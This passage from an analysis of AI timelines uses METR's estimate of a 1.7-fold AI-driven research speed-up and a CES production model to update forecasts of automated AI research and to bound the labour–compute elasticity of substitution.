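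*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) combined the doubled pace with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It concluded that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. Under the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts had been the most aggressive, the model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

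To update their forecast, they kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded simulated histories that didn't match the 1.7. In the rest, the median date for an AI system that makes human AI researchers obsolete is February 2027. If the histories must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date is later, because progress then has to build up more gradually. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

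After weighing these results, they all forecast that such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their dates moved because they used the new evidence to change which simulations they kept, and they did not re-estimate σ. They looked for reasons the model had been wrong, including in its parameters and structure, but reached no firm conclusion.

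Their forecast also drew on a toy model of Davidson's, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if a software-only explosion happens. σ may determine whether one happens. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI researcher of this kind in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

### What METR's estimate implies about σ

Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is much harder than making staff 1.7 times as productive. Greenblatt's formula for AI progress shows why, since faster staff contribute only part of research effort and don't affect the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. Replacing its Cobb-Douglas function with CES, while keeping the weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute and holding research compute fixed, gives the following:

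| σ | Labour speed-up needed for 1.7-fold progress | Pace after a further tenfold rise in labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.7 times | 5.2 times | no limit |
| 0.7 | 4.6 times | 3.0 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.5 | 15 times | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.4 | impossible | – | 1.5 times |

A lab with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 and a lab with a σ of 1 could look almost the same today but very different after another tenfold increase in AI labour.

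METR's estimate counts against very strong complementarity. With these weights, a 1.7-fold acceleration is impossible if σ is below 0.47. This minimum depends on the size of the acceleration. It would be 0.6 if the pace had tripled and AI had caused 80% of the increase, and 0.28 if the pace had risen only 1.3-fold. None of these limits excludes the manufacturing estimate of 0.7, at which research with fixed hardware would still have a ceiling.

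To go further, we would need to know how much AI has increased the lab's effective labour. The 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported implies a σ of about 0.5 if they meant that all their old work went 12 times as fast. But if much of the extra output was work they would never have done without AI, the increase in value could be nearer the 4.8-fold increase in the earlier example, which implies a σ of about 0.7. A 3.7-fold increase would fit Cobb-Douglas. We can't tell from informal polls which of these is right.

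The other unknown is how fast research compute grew. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments could still have grown faster. If it grew as fast as labour, even the lower limits on σ given above would no longer apply.

METR found no significant bottlenecks, which is evidence that the lab is not already close to its ceiling, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who thought the report was missing too much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also wants far more concrete evidence made public. The most useful figures for estimating σ would be Anthropic's monthly experimental compute and AI labour, alongside a measure of the research they produced.
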